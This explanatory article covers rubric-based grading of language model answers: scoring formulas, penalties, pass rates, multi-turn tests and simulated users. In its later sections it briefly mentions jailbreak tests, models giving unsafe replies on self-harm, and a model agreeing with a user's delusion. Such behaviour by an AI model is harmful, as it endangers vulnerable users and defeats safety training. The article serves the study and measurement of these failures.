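# Rubric-based grading of AI text answers: what it measures, where it fails, and whether knowledge-only chat tests are saturating

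## What is rubric-based grading, and why did it come into use?

In rubric-based grading, someone who knows the subject lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and a grader checks free-text answers against that list. Teachers and examiners have marked essays this way for decades. In the past few years, AI researchers have adopted it to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on questions that have no single correct answer.

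A small invented example shows the procedure. A user writes that their father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has a headache, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for him. The model replies that he should avoid ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and that paracetamol is usually the safer choice. Before the test, a doctor wrote three criteria for this question:

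1. The answer advises against ibuprofen.
2. The answer gives the reason, a higher risk of bleeding.
3. The answer warns that regular use of paracetamol can also strengthen warfarin's effect, so a doctor or pharmacist should know about it.

The reply meets criteria 1 and 2 and misses criterion 3. The list is the rubric, each line in it is a criterion, and the grader is the person or model that decides which criteria the answer meets. Criteria usually carry points, which a formula turns into a score. The grader only has to decide whether each of the three statements is true of the reply, not how good the reply is as a whole. Anyone who reads the result can see that the reply left out the paracetamol warning.

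Many educators would call the list above a checklist, because they think a rubric must also describe what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion. AI researchers use the word more loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no statements like the three above. It treats holistic rubrics more as forerunners than as true rubrics. Another survey, *The Rules of the Game* (2026), separates the rubric from "LLM-as-a-judge", the common name for using a language model as grader. The rubric is the standard, and the judge is the model or person that applies it. A model can also judge without a rubric.

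### From essay marking to AI tests

Rubric-based grading grew out of distrust of the single overall mark. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by American college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social and natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they could choose among nine grades. They gave 94% of the papers at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the variation in grades was random or due to individual readers' tastes.

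These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers wanted to bring out disagreement. They left the grading uncontrolled and recruited many readers who did not teach writing. Even so, they found a substantial core of agreement on the papers' general merit, and the systematic differences fell into five "schools of thought". Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, a short history of school rubrics, lists the schools' concerns as ideas, form, flavor (including style and sincerity), mechanics and wording. Only mechanics and wording correlated with scores on the writing tests of the day, so those tests missed most of what readers valued.

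Once the sources of disagreement had names, a marker could score each one separately. By 1974 Diederich had a "rating slip" with eight criteria, each scored on a five-point scale, with ideas and organization counting double. Over two years of testing, the slip gained descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion. Suskie regards this as the first analytic rubric. The word "rubric" did not yet have a settled meaning. In a 1977 monograph on evaluating writing, one contributor used it for a single five-point scale and another used it for something else.

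University examiners disagree about grades, as Diederich's readers did, even when all of them are specialists. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, compared with .96 for the average of all 17. On a German mock exam, 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. In a two-group comparison on another German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. A written scheme therefore reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it, because markers still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently.

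### What the older ways of scoring miss

AI researchers came to rubrics by another route. They began with whatever a computer could mark.

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade. For the warfarin question, the test would offer four painkillers, and the model would have to pick paracetamol. Software can mark that without error, but recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one, and the wrong options can reveal a good deal about which option is right. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in many subjects, where guessing among four options gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model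 had written the extra wrong options, and they made the right one easier to identify without the question. On GoldenSwag, a version of an older test filtered to reduce this kind of shortcut, the small model reached 93%.

Multiple-choice scores can still give a good rough ranking of models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from 31,554 multiple-choice questions, using each model's preferences among the wrong options as well as whether it chose the right one. The estimates correlated at .92 with Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. But multiple choice cannot show whether a model would have thought of the paracetamol warning unprompted. Skill also does not carry over reliably between multiple-choice and written answers. In a study that Nagl cites, help from GPT-4, a 2023 model, raised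 law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essay results.

In reference-based grading, the model writes freely and the grader compares its answer with one good answer supplied by an expert. For years, graders did this by counting shared words, with measures such as ROUGE and BLEU. Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at only .13 to .21. In a separate test on analyses of case law, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

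A language model that checks whether an answer means the same thing as a reference answer does far better. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that software can mark exactly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true marks, a small model reached .97. Multiple-choice versions of the questions reached .26, mostly because models picked the right option on problems they could not solve without the options. For short factual questions, this kind of check may be enough.

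Grading against a reference answer works only when the question is specific enough to have only one correct answer. On BenGER, a collection of German legal cases, the automatic grader disagreed with human graders most over presentation and over conclusions reached by a different route from the reference solution. This method can also be too lenient. If the reference answer to the warfarin question is just "paracetamol", the reply above gets full marks despite the missing warning.

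A grader can also skip the reference and give a single overall mark, say 7 out of 10. This brings back the problem of 1961, with a machine as the reader. According to *The Rules of the Game*, the standards then stay implicit inside the model, and its judgments tend to be inconsistent. When researchers had openly available models grade German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or rubric, the correlation with human grades was near zero. Even a roughly correct mark doesn't show why the answer lost three points.

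A more serious alternative to rubrics is to have graders choose the better of two answers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in the 1920s that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a number on one of them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. A model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, and practicing attorneys scored them with rubrics and also compared them in pairs. The paired choices matched the intended order much more closely, with an average rank correlation of .908, compared with .150 for the rubric scores. Rubric scoring also took more than twice as long.

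Rubrics did poorly here, though the study's design may explain some of the result. Nagl points out that the researchers created the three levels by prompting, so a better answer was better in every respect, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to record those differences. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, either. But the gap is very large, and pairwise comparison is probably better for anyone who only wants a ranking.

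Choosing the better of two answers doesn't measure either one against a fixed standard. If both replies wrongly tell the user to go ahead with ibuprofen, one of them still wins. A model's rank can also fall because a stronger competitor has entered, even if its own answers haven't changed. Rubrics are therefore useful mainly for specifying what an acceptable answer contains and identifying which parts a given answer lacks, and less for ranking answers.

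### Why professional questions needed something else

A legal memo or a piece of medical advice can be right in one part and wrong in another, and two good ones may share few sentences. A good answer may also need to include things the user did not know to ask for. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls these implicit requirements. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs even if the question did not. Chen and colleagues report that implicit requirements make up 39.4% of the criteria in that test. Multiple-choice questions cannot test for them, because printing the point as an option reveals it.

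Experts could have written lists of this kind much earlier, but checking a few dozen criteria on every answer from every model is slow, expensive work for a doctor or a lawyer. Language models only recently became good enough at narrow comparisons to take over that work. Chandak and colleagues remark that automatic matching would have looked far less convincing two years before their study. Chen and colleagues place the first move from overall impressions to explicit criteria in the period up to 2023. In law, Nagl dates the general shift to 2025, when benchmarks and teaching tools converged on having an expert write a rubric for each task and a language model check the answer against it.

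The main fields that now use the method, each with one test as an example, are these:

- Health: HealthBench, from OpenAI, grades replies in realistic health conversations.
- Law: PLawBench grades Chinese legal practice tasks against about 12,500 items written by experts.
- Finance: PRBench, which covers law as well, draws its criteria from 182 credentialed professionals.
- Life science: LifeSciBench, also from OpenAI, has 19,020 criteria for the sort of request a scientist might put to a knowledgeable collaborator.
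- Research reports: ResearchRubrics pairs 101 prompts, on subjects from business planning to history, with 2,593 criteria.

Smaller fields have also adopted rubrics. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), historians wrote a separate rubric for every question, and for one group of tasks they took their standards from the Qing dynasty's regulations for the imperial examination. They rejected accuracy and BLEU because these metrics measure surface similarity, not the use of evidence.

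### Chat answers, agents and physical work

Many of these tests are wholly or partly knowledge-only chat evaluations, in which the model receives and returns text without using tools or acting on anything. The warfarin question is an example, though small changes would take it out of this category.

If the user attaches a table of the father's recent blood tests and the answer has to use it, the model must read data as well as recall pharmacology. The table is an artifact, a file that comes with the task. If the model instead looks up the father's prescriptions, checks them for interactions and sends a message to the pharmacy, it is doing an agentic task. In an agentic task, the model carries out the work itself over many steps with tools, and graders judge what it produces or changes. Drawing the blood for the next test is a hands-on task, which is physical work that a person does, with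 or without advice from an AI.

Rubrics are also used outside chat. PaperBench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published machine-learning research, breaks the task into 8,316 items that a grader can score separately. In agentic tests, a rubric may also cover how the system reached its result, such as whether it chose suitable tools and completed the intermediate goals. Criticism of knowledge-only tests therefore doesn't necessarily apply to rubrics, or vice versa.

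Some tests are only partly knowledge-only chat tests. Every answer in LifeSciBench is free text, but the benchmark supplies 1,062 artifacts with its tasks, so part of it goes beyond knowledge-only chat. ResearchRubrics gives the grader one prompt and one long written reply, as a chat test would, but the systems it tests search the web over many steps before they write. Its scores therefore mix what a model knows with how well it searches.

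A test is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. Saturation depends on the test's format as well as the difficulty of its questions. Chandak and colleagues found that benchmarks that looked nearly saturated in multiple-choice form left more room for improvement when models had to write their own answers.

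## How does a rubric turn an answer into a score?

After the grader has judged the answer on each criterion, a program adds up the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divides by the points available, and averages the results over all the tasks in the test. Test designers can do each step in several ways, and their choices can change which model scores highest.

### A worked example

Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, publish a sample task about tissue from a cervical cancer. The model receives the prompt and three data files once and writes a single answer. The files record which genes are active at many spots across a thin slice of the tissue. The model has to sort the spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two therapies that target a protein on the tumor cells. It also has to report how common each recommended target is inside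 and outside the tumor. The published criteria are these:

| Part of the rubric | Criteria and points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Two clusters are tumor (10); one is cancer-associated fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell (5); one is stroma, the supporting tissue (5); there is no immune cluster (10) | 30 |
| Targets | Names F3, TROP2, HER2, NECTIN4 and HER3 as possible targets (3 each); gives four figures for F3 (2, 1, 1 and 2) | 21 |
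| Treatment | Recommends NECTIN4 (5) and HER3 (5) as targets for this patient; suggests the drugs enfortumab vedotin (6) and patritumab deruxtecan (6); notes that checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immune therapy, may work poorly (3) | 25 |

The published criteria add up to 76 points. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points, which here means 53.2.

Suppose an answer gets all four clusters right (30), names all five targets (15) and recommends NECTIN4 (5). It has 50 of 76 points, or 65.8%, and fails. It can earn six more points by suggesting enfortumab vedotin, a drug aimed at NECTIN4, but only if it also says that the drug is not yet an established treatment for cervical cancer. It then has 56 points, or 73.7%, and passes. If it suggests the drug without this caveat, it gets none of the six points and still fails.

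An answer that recommends no treatment can still pass, even though the prompt asked for a recommendation. If it gets the clusters right, names the five targets, gives the four figures for F3 and makes the remark about checkpoint inhibitors, it earns 54 points, or 71.1%. In a weighted sum, points from one part can make up for a failure in another, and only the size of the weights limits this.

These percentages apply only to the published criteria. The preprint leaves out the criteria that award points for figures on the other four targets. If those figures are also worth six points per target, as they are for F3, the full rubric has 100 points. The answer with 56 points would then fail again, unless it also reported enough of those figures.

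Under the same assumption, the targets would be worth 45 points instead of 21, only because the rubric lists several figures for each one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI systems build financial spreadsheets, prevents this by fixing each category's share of the score in advance. If the designers split a category into more criteria, each criterion is worth less.

Experts usually set the weights by judgment. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), they first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. Sharma and colleagues reserved weights of 4 and 5 for criteria that an adequate answer must meet. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with how necessary a five-person panel considered each criterion. In 10 of the 48 rubrics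 that allowed the comparison, experts tended to give more points to the criteria that the panel considered less necessary.

### Penalties and the floor at zero

The LifeSciBench sample rubrics contain only positive points. Other tests also have negative criteria, which describe something a good answer would not contain. One example from PRBench is that the response discusses a particular section of US tax law that has nothing to do with the question. A "yes" on such a criterion means that the answer has the fault, and it costs points. The usual formula for one answer is:

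score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight, which may be negative, and v is 1 if the verdict is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the denominator leaves out negative weights because the best possible answer has none of the faults they penalize. A perfect answer therefore scores 1, while a bad one can score below zero.

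The warfarin question from the previous section shows how this works. Say that advising against ibuprofen is worth 5 points, giving the bleeding risk as the reason 3, and the warning about regular paracetamol 2. A fourth criterion takes away 8 points if the answer says that a few days of ibuprofen are safe. The table scores three invented replies in three ways:

| Reply | Points | Score | Score with a floor at zero | Score on the full range |
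|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen and gives the reason | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Only tells the user to ask a pharmacist | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Mentions the bleeding risk and the paracetamol warning, but calls a few days of ibuprofen safe | 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

If scores can't go below zero, the dangerous reply gets the same score as the unhelpful one. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores because a wrong answer with fabricated details misleads the user, which is worse than not helping.

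The effect of a floor also depends on where the designers apply it. Suppose model A scores 0.80 on one task and −0.30 on another, while model B scores 0.35 on both. Without a floor, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.35. If every answer has a floor of 0, A's second score becomes 0, its average rises to 0.40, and it overtakes B. Akyürek and colleagues apply the floor only to the average over all tasks, so B would stay ahead. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for rubric grading, limits each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1. Both methods produce final scores between 0 and 1, but a floor on each answer hides the worst failures of a model that is usually good and occasionally dangerous, so it is a poor choice for a test where those failures matter most.

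The last column of the table uses min-normalized scoring, an alternative from PRBench that places each answer between the worst and best possible results, here −8 and 10. The first reply, with 8 points, is 16 points above the bottom of an 18-point range, so it scores 16 ÷ 18, or 0.89. This method keeps the dangerous reply below the unhelpful one without negative scores, but the unhelpful reply gets 0.44 for avoiding a single mistake.

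Min-normalized scoring also gives the same score whether a criterion is worded as a penalty or a reward. If the expert had written the fourth criterion as a positive one, "does not call ibuprofen safe", worth 8 points, the ordinary formula would have given the numbers in the last column. Akyürek and colleagues use min-normalized scoring to compare models by category, because in some categories a task has only negative criteria, which would make the ordinary denominator zero. Autorubric's rule gives the same result when a rubric has only penalties, since the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

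### Yes or no, or something in between

Some tests let the grader give partial credit instead of a simple "yes" or "no", which seems fairer to an answer that half-meets a criterion. Sharma and colleagues used three levels, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and then rescored the same reports with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". The best system, Gemini Deep Research, fell from 67.7% to 61.5%. The other two fell by 6.7 and 7.9 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare if only one test allowed half marks.

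Partial credit can apply to penalties as well, so that a milder fault loses fewer points. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which the top mark on each criterion is 4. Two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 receive marks of 4 and 2, which makes 50 points out of a possible 60. A negative criterion with a weight of −10 receives a mark of 3, which subtracts 30 points. The answer scores 20 out of 60, or 33.3%.

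The drawback of scoring by degree is that graders agree less. In Sharma and colleagues' study, agreement between model graders and humans was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no verdicts than with three options. Some of that gap is expected, since a third option leaves more room for disagreement.

Finer scales separate similar answers better. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and were more consistent across repeated gradings in seven. But they were not reliably more accurate when checked against the majority view of three stronger models. Ratings are useful for training a model, where the aim is to tell several of its attempts apart. For a published test score, yes-or-no criteria are probably better because a reader can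 check them.

### One criterion at a time, or all at once

A test designer also has to decide how many criteria the grader should judge in one request. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe as common, the grader receives the question, the whole answer and a single criterion, writes a short critique and then gives its verdict. Grading one answer to each of LifeSciBench's 750 tasks this way takes 19,020 requests, compared with 750 if each request includes the whole rubric.

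The main argument for grading each criterion in a separate request is that verdicts can influence one another. A grader that has just approved five criteria may be too quick to approve the sixth. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models from 2024. Each model checked whether answers followed a list of instructions, and the paper measured how closely the resulting ranking of answers matched the ranking from human verdicts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored .464 with one request per criterion and .167 with all the criteria together, while Llama 3.1 70B scored .445 and .166. With all the criteria together, the models leaned heavily toward "yes". On student essays the differences were much smaller, and in a few cases the single request did better.

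Newer work points the same way, though less strongly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that grading several criteria together saves effort but lowers accuracy, especially on coding tasks carried out by AI agents. It recommends small batches or single criteria when the budget allows. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three recent low-cost graders with criteria graded together and separately. Their conclusions about whether simpler and much cheaper models could replace these graders were the same either way. They also report that separate requests raise the cost by far less than the number of requests suggests.

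The council paper justifies the single request by saying that the grader then sees the complete answer for every verdict, but separate requests normally include the complete answer too. Lower cost is the better reason to grade everything at once, and anyone who does so should first check on a sample that the verdicts don't drift toward "yes".

### Averaging over tasks

The simplest way to combine tasks is to give each one the same weight, as Liu and colleagues do. The alternative is to pool all the criteria in the test and report the share that a model's answers meet, which makes tasks with longer rubrics count more. One LifeSciBench sample task, about brain imaging, has more than 50 criteria, and another, about an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, has 11. With pooling, the first would count more than four times as much as the second.

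*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of average, calculated from the same verdicts. Its test has 123 finance questions, which AI systems answer by searching the web, and 701 yes-or-no criteria. With all the criteria pooled and counted equally, the model Kimi K3 scored 84.45% and Qwen3.8-Flash 82.31%. When each question was worth 100 points, which experts had divided among its criteria, Qwen3.8-Flash led slightly, 81.23% to 80.83%. The averages differ in both the weight of each question and the weight of each criterion within it, so the reversal can't be attributed to either one alone.

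Equal weight per task is the better default, because a rubric's length depends largely on how finely its writer divided the answer and is a poor guide to the task's importance. The drawback is that a single verdict matters more in a short rubric. In the Alzheimer's task, one wrong verdict on a 9-point criterion changes the task's score by 12.5 percentage points.

### Normalized score and pass rate

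The average described so far is called the normalized score. Many tests also report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the answer reaches a set fraction of the points. Both are calculated from the same verdicts, but the pass rate ignores how far above or below that threshold an answer scores.

Suppose a test has ten tasks, each with a pass mark of 70%. Model A earns 68% of the points on every task, while Model B earns 95% on five tasks and 30% on the other five. A has the higher normalized score, 68% against 62.5%, but it passes no tasks and B passes half. Someone who edits every answer anyway might prefer A, because its drafts are always close to passing. B would be better for someone who needs finished work, provided they can tell which answers are good.

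The same thing happens with real models. Wang and colleagues count a question as passed only if the answer meets every criterion:

| Model | Weighted score | Questions passed, of 123 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.75% | 55 | 44.72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.41% | 63 | 51.22% |

Gemini scored slightly more points, but DeepSeek completed eight more questions. The researchers report only one run per model, so the differences could shrink or grow in a repeat.

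The top of the same ranking shows a less convincing reversal. Claude Opus 5 had the higher weighted score, 87.61% against 85.92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sol had the higher pass rate, 71.54% against 69.11%. But Sol had no valid result for six questions and Opus for one, and the researchers counted these as complete failures. If only questions with valid results are counted, Sol's weighted score is about 90.3% and Opus's about 88.3%, so Sol leads on both measures. Scoring a missing answer as zero makes sense if the test measures whether users are helped, but less so if it measures what the model knows, because a technical fault is little evidence of that.

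A pass rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. Requiring every criterion is reasonable in FinFIRST, where a question has about six on average, but would be very harsh in LifeSciBench, where the average is 25. If an answer had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all six about 74% of the time and all 25 about 28% of the time. A pass mark of 70% avoids this problem, but one answer can then pass while a nearly identical one fails, as with the two cervical cancer answers that differed by one drug. An answer can also pass with an essential part missing.

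It helps to report both the share of points a model earns and its pass rate, because the gap between them shows how much of the score comes from incomplete work. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, earned at least half the points on 109 LifeSciBench tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time.

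## How is a conversation of several turns graded?

The scoring rules described so far assume one prompt and one answer. In a conversation, the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier ones, and a mistake by the model may not become apparent until several messages later.

Suppose a user asks for help planning a family weekend and mentions in passing that their father takes warfarin. Four messages later, they write that their father has a headache and ask what to buy at the pharmacy. A test designer can write the conversation in advance, up to and including the pharmacy question, and grade only the model's reply to that question. Alternatively, another model can play the user and respond to the tested model, while the grader checks every reply. The grader can also read the finished conversation and apply criteria to it as a whole, such as whether the model ever suggested a drug that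 is dangerous with warfarin.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history, verdict on the last reply | Whether the model uses facts and instructions from earlier messages | Mistakes the model would have made along the way |
| Simulated user, verdict on every reply | Faults that develop as the user reacts to the model | Faults that no single reply shows |
| Criteria for the whole conversation | Contradictions, forgotten instructions, questions the model never asked | How often a fault occurred, if the verdict is a single yes or no |

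Designers can combine these, for example by applying whole-conversation criteria to a conversation with a simulated user.

### A fixed history and one verdict

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, published 273 conversation histories of up to ten turns. Each ends with a user message that the tested model has to answer. The cases fall into four categories:

- Inference memory (113 cases): a user mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes without repeating it.
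- Instruction retention (69): a user says at the start that all film suggestions must suit a general audience, and the last reply must still respect this.
- Self-coherence (50): an earlier reply said to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user now suggests that only choosing a book remains, and the model should not simply agree.
- Version editing (41): after several changes to a schedule, the user goes back to an earlier version.

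Every case has its own yes-or-no criterion, which the grader can check by reading only the last reply. For the desserts, the criterion is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Its writer has already worked out what the conversation requires, so the grader doesn't have to. Model graders agreed with human raters on about 93% of verdicts when they used these criteria, but on only 36% when they were given the raw conversation and a general description of success and failure. Human raters failed roughly three-quarters of the replies, so the graders without the criteria probably passed many bad replies because they overlooked the same details as the tested models.

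The final score is the average of the four categories' pass rates, so one version-editing case counts almost three times as much as one inference-memory case.

When *MultiChallenge* came out, the best of six leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. By April 2026, Muse Spark led Scale AI's leaderboard for the test with 75.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro with 69.2%. Their margins of error overlap, so Scale AI ranks all three first. These standings predate GPT-6 Astra and other newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended reasoning but 37.2% with the maximum amount, which seems more likely to reflect a technical fault than a real loss of ability.

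Gupta and Siegel (March 2026) asked in *MultiChallenge Update* whether 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. The top three models have since passed it. Version editing was the hardest category in their results, with a best score of 57.5%, compared with 82.0% for inference memory. They had also replaced the grader and revised 54 cases, a fifth of the test, to remove ambiguities, so scores from before and after these changes are not strictly comparable.

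The main weakness of a fixed history is that the tested model didn't write its own side of it. To produce the MultiChallenge cases, one model played the user and tried to make another fail, with the second model drawn at random from the six leading models. Human editors then changed about a quarter of the text. In the self-coherence cases, a model therefore has to stay consistent with statements that usually came from a different model. A model that would have given better advice may have good reason to depart from them. The editors also kept only cases that at least three of the six models failed, which biases the test against those six.

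Safety tests can have the same problem. OpenAI described its offline tests for GPT-5.1 as typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from earlier models. Such a test can show whether a model recovers from that behavior, but not whether it would have behaved that way itself.

### A simulated user and a verdict on every reply

OpenAI now also tests its models in conversations that develop in response to their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the method for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, which is unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. A simulated user behaves realistically but tries to draw out bad replies. The test checks every reply against OpenAI's policies, rather than only the final one as in its standard tests, and reports the share that comply. OpenAI says the simulations have been particularly useful where older tests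 had saturated.

GPT-5.5 Instant complied in 99.9% of messages on mental health, 96.3% on emotional reliance and 91.3% on self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a later and more capable model, did better on all three subjects than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built these tests around situations its models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

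### Counting messages or conversations

The share of conversations that are faultless can be much lower than the share of messages that comply. If each model message complies with probability p, independently of the others, a conversation with n model messages is faultless with probability pⁿ. At 98% compliance per message, about 82% of conversations with ten model messages are faultless (0.98¹⁰). At 95%, about 60% are.

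Faults are unlikely to be independent, though. Once a model has agreed with a user's delusion, that agreement stays in the conversation, and the next reply may build on it. The table shows how much this could matter for 100 conversations of ten messages each. The last two columns give the extremes, with every fault in a different conversation or all the faults in as few conversations as possible.

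| Messages that comply | Faultless if faults are independent | Faultless if faults are spread out | Faultless if faults are packed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82 | 80 | 98 |
| 95% | 60 | 50 | 95 |
| 91.3% (GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm) | 40 | 13 | 91 |

OpenAI doesn't report how long its simulated conversations are or what share of them have no fault. For the self-harm result, that share could be almost anywhere between the extremes in the last row. Because faults cluster, 40 looks too pessimistic as a central guess, but the published figure isn't enough to determine the actual share.

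Counting messages also gives a serious fault less weight in a longer conversation. One dangerous reply among ten gives 90% compliance, and the same reply among forty gives 97.5%. For self-harm, where a single reply may cause harm, the share of faultless conversations is more useful. Publishing both numbers would be better still, because together they show whether faults are concentrated in a few conversations.

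OpenAI already grades a stricter unit, the full set of attempts, in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts. Statistics on real use also depend on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency, compared with 0.01% of messages.

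### Criteria for the whole conversation

Some faults appear only when the messages are read together. If a model recommends one dose in its second reply and a different dose in its eighth, each reply might pass on its own. A model may also give reasonable advice throughout but never ask which other medicines the father takes. In some of the self-harm and violence tests for GPT-6 Astra, no single message typically reveals that the user may intend harm, but the whole conversation can make it clear.

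Whole-conversation criteria can also make a memory test stricter. MultiChallenge checks the rule about family films only in the last reply. A criterion that no reply may suggest an unsuitable film would catch a model that forgot the rule halfway through but happened to pick a suitable film at the end.

The drawback is that the grader has to read everything, and general impressions of a long exchange are unreliable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people talked to an AI customer-service agent and then rated the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its ratings were higher than the people's by 18% of the rating scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. A narrow criterion like the one about films is therefore probably safer than a question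 about how well the conversation went.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied the simulated users themselves. They took 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses tools to serve airline and retail customers, and had 451 people play the customers. They then had 31 simulators play the customers in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

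The simulators made the agent's work easier because they tended to volunteer details at once, stay polite and rarely complain. Of the messages from people, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When Zhou and colleagues used a prompt to tell a simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits moved closer to those of people, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

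Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated customers can be harder to serve than real people as well as easier. They chose 18 retail tasks from the same test, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer in five runs. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, its success rate with people was only 39.0%. Part of the first gap is a selection effect, because tasks GPT-4o failed five times out of five will tend to look easier in any new trial, but this doesn't explain the second gap.

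An average can hide such errors. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was 50% by design. With speakers of Standard American English it was 50.6%, but at a given difficulty level the two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the average difference at a given difficulty level was 20.3 points. Results also depended on which model simulated the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

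Customer service has fixed goals and policies, so these numbers may not carry over to open-ended chat, but the pattern of overly helpful simulated users seems to. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains, including health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a character tailored to the task, wrote 2,102. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote only 90. Simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback than real users, so the researchers warn that tests built on them may overrate chatbots.

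A model grader can't reliably judge whether a simulated user is realistic. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model grader rated how closely messages resembled a human user's, and gave real messages an average of 4.07 and model-written versions 2.94. The largest gap was in how users spread information over their messages. But in *ToolTurns* (2026), a model grader scored simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 to 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer and the users more cooperative. The rubric rewarded sustained, coherent follow-up, which real users often don't provide.

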